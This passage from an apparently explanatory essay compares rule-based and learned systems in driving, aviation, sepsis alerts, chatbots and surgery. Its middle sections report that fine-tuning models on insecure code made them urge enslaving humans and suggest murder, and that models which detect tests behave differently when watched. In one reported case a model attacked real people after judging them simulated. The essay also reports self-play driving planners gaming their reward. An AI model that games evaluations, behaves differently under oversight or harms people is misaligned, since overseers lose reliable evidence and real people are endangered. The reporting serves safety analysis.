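where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and $D$ is the family's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. With $D = 10$, 100,000 inputs from each place and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is 0.20. With $D$ at a million, which is small for a modern network, a billion inputs from each place would still leave it at 0.83. Calculating the joint error also requires right answers from the new conditions, and if engineers had plenty of those they could simply test the system there.

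Other versions of the bound separate the kinds of change. The bound in Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) has one term for covariate shift and another for *posterior drift*, Tian's name for a change in the relationship between input and answer. But that version counts every difference between the old and new inputs, including those that could never affect a braking decision. Ben-David and colleagues introduced their divergence partly to avoid counting such differences.

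### Brittleness and the reason for Cyc

Symbolic AI researchers met the problem of unforeseen cases long before deep learning. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) gave it as one of two reasons for starting the Cyc project, along with the labour of building large programs. They quoted John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who wrote that expert systems are hard to extend beyond their original scope and "usually do not recognize their own limitations".

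McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended. McCarthy expected a doctor to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too. MYCIN had no rules about dehydration, and its output would give no sign that the prescription was incomplete.

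Lenat and his co-workers observed that when people's specialist knowledge runs out, they fall back on more general knowledge. Some of that is encyclopedic, and some is common sense that encyclopedia writers assume readers already have, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. A later example from Cyc, given in Cognitive World, is that someone who owns a thing also owns all its parts. A program with enough of this knowledge could, in principle, reject an absurd conclusion even if no specialist had written a rule against it.

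Cyc was also supposed to reason by analogy. A stuck doctor, for example, may find it helpful to think of a disease as an invading army that has to be contained. Cyc could match bacteria to soldiers and drugs to weapons, then find a military tactic with no medical counterpart and suggest one. The same paper includes a nearly useless analogy between juries and doughnuts, which both come in twelves. Telling useful resemblances from useless ones is a serious difficulty for a program that falls back on loose resemblances in unfamiliar cases.

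Cyc never reached the range of a language model. In 1985 its builders considered machine learning as a cure for brittleness but decided that it would not scale up without a large base of knowledge about the world. They were right about the need for knowledge, but networks later acquired much of it from text that nobody had translated into logic. A current language model would be very unlikely to overlook a cholera patient's need for fluids. Learned systems now have a large advantage in avoiding the kind of failure that worried Lenat most, in which a program lacks some fact that every adult knows.

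### When nothing fits

People often contrast a rule set that stops when no rule applies with a network that always produces an answer. The contrast is partly right. A network that classifies images turns each one into a set of scores, and there is always a highest score. The score can also be misleadingly high. Suppose the red-light brake reduces each scene to one number $r$, the redness of the brightest growing patch, which ran from 0 to 1 in training. Its output is

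$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(8r - 4)}}$$

and the car brakes when this exceeds 0.5. A scene with no red gives 0.02, and the reddest brake light in the training set gives 0.98. A neon shop sign with $r = 1.5$ gives 0.9997. The network is most confident about an input unlike anything in its training data, because the formula simply continues in the direction it was already going. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that a common type of network does this in general. As the numbers in an input grow, its confidence approaches certainty in almost every direction. Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far a real camera image can go.

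But many rule sets always give an answer too. The one-line brake does nothing whenever its condition is false, so it behaves the same way when no rule covers the situation as when the road is clear. MYCIN's failure on cholera was worse in one respect, because a rule did apply. An author can end a rule set with "otherwise, ask a person", which will catch every case that matches no rule but not one that matches the wrong rule.

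Stopping can also be dangerous. On its first flight in June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 carried guidance software written for the slower Ariane 4. A number related to the rocket's sideways speed became too large for the 16 bits the program allowed. Engineers had left that calculation unprotected because the number could not get that large on Ariane 4's path. The program detected the error and shut its unit down, as the engineers had specified. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after ignition. The code had worked well in the conditions it was written for, and it failed because of a covariate shift, even though the system had no learned parts.

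Builders can also give a learned system a way to abstain, such as by sending low-confidence cases to a person. The system wouldn't send the shop sign, though, because its confidence score is so high. A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs might catch it, but that detector is usually learned too, and engineers have to test it to find out what it misses. With a rule set, they can at least work out exactly which cases reach the final "otherwise".

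### What learned systems lose

The standard measurements come from image recognition and are now old. Researchers long compared vision networks using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The networks' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, though nobody had tried to make the new photographs harder. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, so the old scores were still a fair guide to which network was better, but they underestimated how often each would be wrong on new photographs.

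Two years later OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions, greatly narrowed the gap. It matched an older network's 76 per cent on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled pictures. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the older network scored 25 per cent and CLIP scored 60. On household objects photographed from odd angles and in odd places, they scored 33 and 72. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues traced most of CLIP's advantage to the variety of its training images. A little variety in training also helped a lot in CoinRun.

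Training on more varied data helps, but largely by making fewer conditions unfamiliar. It's uncertain how much it helps with conditions missing from even a huge collection. This is harder to measure in today's largest models, because they train on so much of the internet that testers seldom know which inputs are new to them. These results also don't show that rules would have done better, since nobody has written rules that can recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs.

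### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models have also failed in a way that the image benchmarks did not measure. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. Its answers also changed on subjects unrelated to programming. Its response to a request for philosophical thoughts was that AI should enslave humans, and its response to someone unhappy with her husband included a suggestion to have him killed.

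On questions the researchers selected, the retrained model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, up from 0 per cent for the original. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50 per cent of the time after retraining, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Because the questions were selected, these rates do not measure how often an ordinary user would see such answers.

In the control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. The insecure code alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply, since the assistant is helping a teacher when the insecure code is requested but quietly sabotaging a customer when it is not.

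They then produced the same effect with numbers by having a model continue number sequences under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned", deleting the instruction, and training GPT-4o on the resulting sequences, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The trained model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question was formatted like the training data. Format also mattered for models trained on insecure code. Asking for the answer inside a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in models that had seemed unaffected when asked plainly, so testing with only plain questions could have missed the problem.

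Stopping the training early does not look like an easy fix, because the broad change and the narrow skill develop together. The effect also appeared in a model that had not had the extra training that turns a text predictor into a polite assistant, so it does not depend on that training.

Other researchers have found the same pattern with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 per cent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), one group found internal features resembling a "misaligned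 persona", whose activity predicted the effect and could control it. If training strengthens a character the model already represents more easily than it teaches one bad habit, it would strengthen the character's other habits too, which would explain why the misalignment spreads beyond the subject of the training data.

The size of the effect varies with the training data, the model and the training method. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also shows that models that misbehave at the same overall rate can do so in quite different ways, which a single percentage doesn't capture. It proposes a benchmark that separates a real change in behaviour from a loss of ability, which could otherwise be mistaken for misalignment.

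Betley and colleagues distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful answers are diffuse and don't serve any one goal. A company that adapts a model with its own data therefore has to test it far outside the subject of that data. Rule sets have no close equivalent to this failure. A new rule in XCON could displace an old one, but only in orders that matched both. A bad rule about disk drives could not have affected anything beyond computer configuration, and if it did cause problems in other orders, an engineer could trace them.

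### When a model suspects a test

All pre-release testing relies on a system behaving in use much as it does in the test. The change from testing to use is itself a distribution shift, and language models increasingly detect it. In one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

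A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tries to measure cases in which the suspicion affects what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found such cases in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changes, or in which direction. This criticism is fair, since with a figure of 43 per cent the tests could be slightly off or badly misleading.

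Some evidence suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk from Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn reported that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task in which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a line at the start telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

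OpenAI found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made it do much better if the stated purpose was correct and much worse if it was not. A model that thinks the point is to finish the job despite obstacles may treat a warning as one more obstacle. The effect of stating the purpose may also explain peralice's result, because a line about measuring behaviour hints at the purpose.

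So awareness can bias a test in either direction, and more testing of the same kind does not remove the bias. Suppose a model cheats in 7 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 34 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects nine tests out of ten, testers will measure

$$0.9 \times 7\% + 0.1 \times 34\% = 9.7\%$$

A million more tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 9.7 per cent rate found in testing. If the model does not suspect a test during real use, the rate there is 34 per cent. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. If a classifier can distinguish tests from real use almost perfectly, the divergence between them is near its maximum of 2, and good test results guarantee almost nothing about real use.

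The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a test, can do direct harm. In July 2026, during AISI's security testing, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the test and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. A model's belief that it is in a test is therefore a poor excuse for bad behaviour there, and the investigators advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

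Developers are trying to make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* uses real conversations with a recent model, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model would behave after release. This should give the new model fewer clues that it is being tested. The method can't cover uses that nobody has tried yet, which a more capable model is likely to attract.

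Rule-based software can also behave differently in tests. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, since a car on a test stand runs at speed without anyone steering. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that detector deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone asking for it, and its developer can't remove the ability by deleting a line of code.

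## The same task done by rules and by learning

Calculating $\Delta$, the extra harm from choosing learning for a given job, requires testing both kinds of system on that job under the same conditions. Waymo's record compares learned driving with human drivers, but researchers have run many comparisons of rules and learning in simulated driving, where two programs can face exactly the same traffic.

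### Driving in a simulator

A self-driving car's *planner* uses the positions of nearby road users to compute the car's path for the next few seconds. Since 2023 researchers have compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In each 15-second test, a planner can score up to 100 points for progress, comfort and safe distances. Causing a collision or leaving the road usually reduces the score to zero. In the *reactive* version, the other vehicles respond to the car instead of replaying their recorded movements.

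Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that a rule more than twenty years old beat every established learned planner they tested. The rule, called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration to

$$a - a\left[\left(\frac{v}{u}\right)^{k} + \left(\frac{m}{s}\right)^{2}\right]$$

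where $v$ is the speed, $u$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $m$ a safety margin. People choose the acceleration limit $a$ and the exponent $k$. Take $a = 1$ metre per second squared, $k = 4$, a margin of 10 metres and a car at half its target speed. With a gap of 40 metres it accelerates at 0.875. At 10 metres it begins to slow, and at 5 metres it brakes at about 3. Unlike the one-line brake, this rule does respond when a car follows too closely at a matching speed.

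Dauner and colleagues built a planner, PDM-Closed, on top of IDM. It runs IDM with five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates the 15 resulting paths, and picks the one with the highest score. In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92, plain IDM scored 77, and the best of the established learned planners scored 72.

Those learned planners were trained to imitate human drivers. Another network, PDM-Open, predicted the human driver's path better than any other planner in the study but scored only 54 when it drove the simulated car. Its small errors took the car to positions that were rare in the recordings of human driving, where it made larger errors. The team also won the 2023 nuPlan competition with a hybrid planner. Its network adjusted only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never acted on. When the team let a network adjust the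 whole plan, the driving score fell from 92 to 58.

The test favoured the rules in several ways. Every planner received exact positions and a detailed map, so none had to cope with perception errors. PDM-Closed chose its path with a formula that closely resembled the benchmark's scoring, whereas the learned planners imitated human drivers, who were not trying to score well on it. The other vehicles in the reactive test also ran on IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the benchmark's paper, acknowledges that this may have given the IDM planner an unfair advantage.

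Most nuPlan scenarios are also quite ordinary. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) added roadworks, crashed cars, jaywalkers and compulsory lane changes to nuPlan recordings to make 80 harder scenarios, called interPlan. PDM-Closed scored 42, and five learned planners scored between 4 and 25. The 42 overstates how well PDM-Closed did, because it can't change lanes and so never reached the required lane in the lane-change tests, but still got 62 points in them for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. At crash sites it stopped behind the wrecks and scored zero. One learned planner changed lanes in time at some of those sites and scored 18.

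Learned planners have since caught up in ordinary traffic, mainly by learning from practice instead of imitation. *CaRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning in simulation and scored 90.6. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 93.8 for GIGAFLOW, which learned by driving among copies of itself and never saw nuPlan's data, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed. Both learned planners had practised recovering from their own mistakes, which a planner that only copies good drivers never does. The 2023 result now looks more like evidence against imitation than against learning in general.

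In rare scenarios, a rule-based planner still clearly outperforms the learned planners that researchers have tested. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) built RAD, a planner that adds abilities PDM-Closed lacked. It looks for a new route at every step, can change lanes, and relaxes some traffic rules when something blocks the road. On interPlan, RAD scored 72, their learned planner LAD, built on a small language model, scored 40, and a hybrid of the two scored 74.

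| Planner | Type | Ordinary traffic (reactive) | Rare scenarios (interPlan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| RAD | Mostly rules | – | 72 |
| FlowDrive | Learned by imitation | 85 | 37 |
| LAD | Learned by imitation, with language | – | 40 |
| CaRL | Learned by trial and reward | 91 | – |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by trial and reward | 94 | – |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94 | 54 |

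The table has no interPlan scores for the two planners that learned by trial and reward. RAD's designers knew how PDM-Closed had failed and wrote rules to fix those failures. They also added a library of manoeuvres that a program had grouped from recorded driving. Brittleness is often easy to fix once somebody has seen the failure, but RAD's interPlan score doesn't show whether it would do as well on a kind of scenario that its designers had not seen.

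Scores mix safety with comfort and progress, so the collision counts in Le Large and colleagues' study are more useful here. Over 1,118 ordinary scenarios, the rule-based PDM-Closed caused 25 collisions, as did FlowDrive\*, a version of the learned planner FlowDrive with hand-written post-processing. The researchers then replaced both planners' internal safety checks with a stricter one, which rejects any plan that leads to a predicted collision within two seconds and brakes hard if no safe plan remains. That cut the collisions to 17 for PDM-Closed and 15 for FlowDrive\*. Mosaic, which picks the better of the two plans at each step, caused 16 with the check and 40 without it. The simple written check reduced collisions far more than the choice between planners, which made almost no difference.

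*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) dropped the assumption of perfect vision. Look took UniAD, a learned system that drives from camera images, kept its vision and replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. In a simulator with realistic images, nine of them scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8 points, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner. In 80 scenarios with a standing car, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the best textbook planner hit it 13 times. When another car steered straight at the vehicle, the textbook planner had no advantage, because the forecasts it relied on did not predict such behaviour. Picking the best of sixteen slightly overstates the rules' advantage, though the runner-up scored almost as much. UniAD is also old, and one newer learned system scored 44.9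 on the same scenarios.

The results also depend on the simulated traffic. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM vehicles with network-controlled ones and report that this shows the advantages of learned planners more clearly. The new traffic is closer to human driving, but because the network learned from human driving, the traffic may also favor planners that learned the same way.

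Average scores can also hide faults that would be serious on a public road. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes planners that trained among copies of themselves for eventual use in Tartu, Estonia. They negotiated intersections without collisions in the researchers' constructed scenarios, but they ignored stop signs and gamed their reward at traffic-light stop lines. They also relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, and drivers on a public road are probably less accommodating than the copies they trained with.

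### Avoiding collisions in the air

Large airliners carry a system that tells the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. TCAS II, the version that countries have required since the 1990s, consists of hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. TCAS projects both aircraft's paths forward in straight lines. If they will pass too close too soon, it calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended after a five-second delay, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then recommends the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough room.

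TCAS has been very successful. Simulations suggest that it reduces the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and their pilots obey it. But its assumptions can fail. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. Katz and colleagues count the rigidity of the TCAS logic among the factors. TCAS also raises many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace. Engineers have trouble reducing them because, as with XCON, the effects of changing one rule are hard to predict, and in TCAS those effects can include a change in collision risk.

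Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table of numbers. For each situation $s$ and each possible instruction $a$, including no instruction, the table stores a value

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

In the version for airliners, a situation consists of the height difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time until they are too close horizontally. People choose the penalties $R$, which are large for a collision and small for an alert. They also write the model $P$, which gives the chance of each next situation $s'$ and allows for slow pilots and unpredictable manoeuvres. A computer then fills in the whole table by *dynamic programming*, working backwards from the moment of closest approach.

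For example, suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 2 for an alert. If the risk of collision is 1 per cent when the pilot does nothing and 0.1 per cent when the pilot climbs, the expected penalties are 10 and 3, so ACAS X tells the pilot to climb. If the risk from doing nothing is only 0.2 per cent, its expected penalty is 2, which is less than the 3 for climbing, so the system gives no alert.

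A computer builds the ACAS X table by calculating the best instruction for every situation on a grid, according to a written objective, so the table is neither hand-written nor a product of deep learning. Some of its behaviour looks odd at first. It gives no instruction when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would help, since an alert would only add a penalty. It also sometimes delays an instruction when the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, until it is clearer which will end up above the other. Because the objective is written down, there is little room for the table to be optimised for some other goal that merely fitted the training data, as a network might be. If the table goes wrong, engineers can look for the fault in the penalties, the model of aircraft and pilots, or the spacing of the grid.

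*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports Federal Aviation Administration results for TCAS and a prototype of ACAS X on the same simulated encounters. A *near mid-air collision* means two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS X prototype | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions per million, in 6.0 million encounters | 218 | 174 | 20% |
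| Near collisions per million, in 75.2 million encounters | 436 | 363 | 17% |
| Near collisions per million, in 100,000 more dangerous encounters | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted per aircraft, in 293,101 encounters | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversed instructions in the same encounters | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

ACAS X reduced both alerts and collisions. Engineers could halve the alerts from TCAS by making it less sensitive, but they would normally expect more collisions as a result.

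ACAS X had advantages besides the method, however. Its designers had decades of experience with TCAS and much faster computers, and it accounts for uncertainty about where the other aircraft is, whereas TCAS works from a single best estimate. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop ACAS X, also ran the studies. These were simulations, so the results depend on how well the models describe real pilots. In their own tests, Lee and colleagues assumed that pilots always obey after a fixed delay. They searched 100 encounters for ways to make a prototype fail and found near collisions in 18, some because an aircraft changed height while its pilot was still reacting. Because they were looking for failures, the 18 per cent does not measure how often the system would fail in ordinary use. Engineers have since compressed tables like those in ACAS X into neural networks, which other researchers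 have tried to verify.

### Spotting sepsis in hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors want to treat it early, but a system that raises too many false alarms wastes their time and leads them to ignore it. One score, qSOFA, gives a patient one point each for rapid breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, and a patient with two or more points may be in danger. A nurse can calculate the score without a computer, but researchers chose the three signs by analysing more than a million hospital records. qSOFA is therefore closer to the manual credit scorecard than to a rule that someone made up.

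Epic's sepsis model, which the company sold to hundreds of American hospitals, was also fairly simple, a form of logistic regression with weights fitted to about 405,000 patient records. In a 2021 test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, Andrew Wong and colleagues found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays, but only 12 per cent of those alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. Its chance of ranking a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Wong's team did not test a simple score alongside the model, so their result is evidence against one product but provides little evidence about rules.

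In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, made it less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. In a larger Michigan study of the original model, published in 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that it scored well, at 0.87, when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 0.62 when they counted those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Before doctors had ordered a blood culture, it did little better than chance, which supports the concern that it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected.

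Other learned models have beaten simple scores. In 2015 Katharine Henry and colleagues reported that their model for predicting septic shock scored 0.83 on this ranking measure, against 0.73 for a standard hand-set warning score. In 2024 Dana Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on a broader task, predicting which patients would die or need intensive care within a day, using data from more than 360,000 hospital stays. The learned model eCART scored 0.895, and NEWS, a hand-set score based on vital signs, scored 0.829. Epic's learned model scored 0.808, below NEWS. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in eCART.

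A better ranking helps patients only if it changes their treatment. In a trial at five Saudi hospitals, researchers switched on alerts ward by ward in random order, using qSOFA, a score based on three yes-or-no questions. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues reported in 2024 that, among about 60,000 patients, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15 per cent lower with the alerts after statistical adjustment. Studies of two learned systems, TREWS and COMPOSER, found relative reductions in deaths of 17 to 19 per cent among patients with sepsis, but their designs were weaker. The TREWS study compared patients whose doctors responded quickly with those whose doctors did not, and the COMPOSER study compared patients before and after the hospital introduced the system. Learned models can rank patients better than simple scores, but of these three studies, only the qSOFA trial was randomised.

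### A chatbot for eating disorders

Tessa was a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues built and tested a version that could give only prewritten replies. They thought AI was not ready for these users. "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails," Fitzsimmons-Craft says in WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

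In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added generative AI to write new answers. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day, and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This advice is ordinary for many adults but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which offered Tessa to the public, took it down within a day of receiving her screenshots.

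Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the new feature was part of a systems upgrade that NEDA's contract covered. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have agreed.

They also disagree about an earlier complaint. In October 2022 Tessa told Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with fruit. Rauws said this text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. If both are right, somebody added unsuitable text to the rule-based part without asking the experts who had designed it.

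Tessa is weaker evidence against learning than it first appears, because the change replaced tested replies with untested ones as well as rules with a language model, and nobody has published how often either version gave harmful advice. But the kind of system did affect how thoroughly experts could check the replies. An expert can read every reply in a fixed list before a patient sees it, and anyone who reviewed the snack advice could have deleted it permanently. With a generative model, experts can only check a sample of the possible replies. A fixed list, however, has no useful answer to a question its writers did not expect.

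### Navigation in sinus surgery

The TruDi system shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021, about three years after TruDi went on sale. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight reports about the device before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, the FDA received at least 100 reports, which described injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025.

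That is about 8/3 = 2.7 reports a year before and, over roughly four years, 100/4 = 25 a year after. The rate rose about ninefold, far too much to be chance. But the number of reports per year depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = N \times p \times q$$

$N$ is the number of operations, $p$ the chance that something goes wrong in each, and $q$ the chance that somebody reports it. Only $p$ measures the device's safety, and there are no public figures for any of the three. If surgeons used TruDi 500 times a year before the change and 5,000 times a year after, reports per operation would have fallen slightly, from 0.53 to 0.50 per cent. If use tripled and people became twice as likely to report a problem, $p$ would have risen by a little over half. If neither use nor the likelihood of reporting changed, $p$ would have risen ninefold.

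The reports are also unconfirmed. The FDA warns that they often lack detail, that several may describe one event, and that they can't establish blame on their own. Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was. Acclarent had said the machine learning identified parts of the anatomy and calculated the shortest path between two points, so it's unclear whether the learned part produced the errors.

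Two patients who had strokes after surgery have sued. One suit alleges the product was "arguably safer" before the change and that Acclarent aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking the device or its AI to any injury.

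Integra is right that the reports don't prove cause, but they don't rule it out either, and a ninefold rise is a good reason to investigate. Records of how many operations used each software version, and whether the learned features were switched on, would help far more than another hundred reports.

### What the better systems had in common

Rules did best where a few clean measurements described the situation and people could define a good outcome. A planner that receives exact positions and speeds can do most of its work with geometry alone. A good learned model did better when each of many measurements carried only a little useful information, as with a patient whose condition was worsening.

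How a system learned mattered as much as whether it learned. The imitation planners and Epic's original sepsis model learned from records of people who were already handling the problem. The recorded drivers rarely strayed from a safe path, and doctors had often begun to act before the sepsis model raised its score. GIGAFLOW learned from the consequences of its own actions in simulation, and the ACAS X table came from a computer calculating the consequences of actions in advance. Both outperformed the hand-written systems they were compared with. eCART shows that training on records can be enough, at least for ranking patients.

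Most of these jobs are narrow, with a handful of possible actions and a result that someone can measure within seconds or days. The comparisons exist because people could write competent rules for these jobs. Nobody can write adequate rules for some other tasks, such as answering any question the public might type. For those, the realistic alternative to learning is to use a person or not automate the work. Tessa's designers chose to automate only the part of the conversation for which they could write the replies.

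## What can be proved or tested before a system is used

Tessa's designers could read every reply their chatbot might give before a patient saw it. Most systems have far too many possible outputs for that, so engineers must either prove a property for a whole range of inputs or test a sample and argue that the system will behave the same way on the rest. Both methods work on rules and on networks, though not equally well.

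### Putting a question to a network

ACAS X, which beat the hand-written TCAS in simulation, looks up its instructions in a table. The table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it. Each network covers one combination of previous instruction and time until the aircraft reach the same height. It takes in five numbers (the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, its heading, and both speeds) and scores five possible instructions, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. One of the five is "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can carry on as it is.

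*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can check whether such a network ever answers "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching head-on. (Guy Katz is a different person from the Katz who surveyed aircraft collision avoidance.) The program searches for an input that breaks a stated property. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range, whereas simulating even a million encounters would leave the cases between them untested. The range here covered intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about three degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at more than 960 feet per second.

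The method depends on how these networks calculate. Each node adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $z$, then passes on

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A node is either active, and passes $z$ on unchanged, or inactive, and passes on zero. If we knew the state of every node, the network would reduce to linear formulas, and we could use the simplex method, a standard algorithm, to check whether any input breaks the property. But $n$ nodes have $2^n$ combinations of states, so each aircraft network, with 300 nodes, has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations.

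A network with two nodes shows how this works. The nodes compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and the output is the first minus the second. Suppose we want to prove that the output cannot exceed 2 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Each node is either active or inactive, so four cases cover the infinitely many inputs in that range. If only the first node is active, $x$ is positive and the output equals $x$, so it is at most 1. If only the second is active, the output is negative. The nodes can be both active or both inactive only when $x$ is 0, and then the output is 0.

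If we had asked only about $x$ between 0.2 and 1, the second node would always have received a negative number, so we could have marked it inactive from the start and skipped half the cases. Reluplex saves most of its work this way. It ignores the max conditions at first, works out limits on what each node can receive, and splits into cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. After it had split on about a tenth of the nodes, the limits often determined whether each remaining node was active or inactive.

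For the head-on question, Reluplex proved in under eight hours that none of the 42 networks concerned would output "clear of conflict". Checking a property about distant, slow intruders took more than four days, and the program ran out of time on four of the 45 networks. It also found a fault, an input for which one network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Engineers had already noticed the discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

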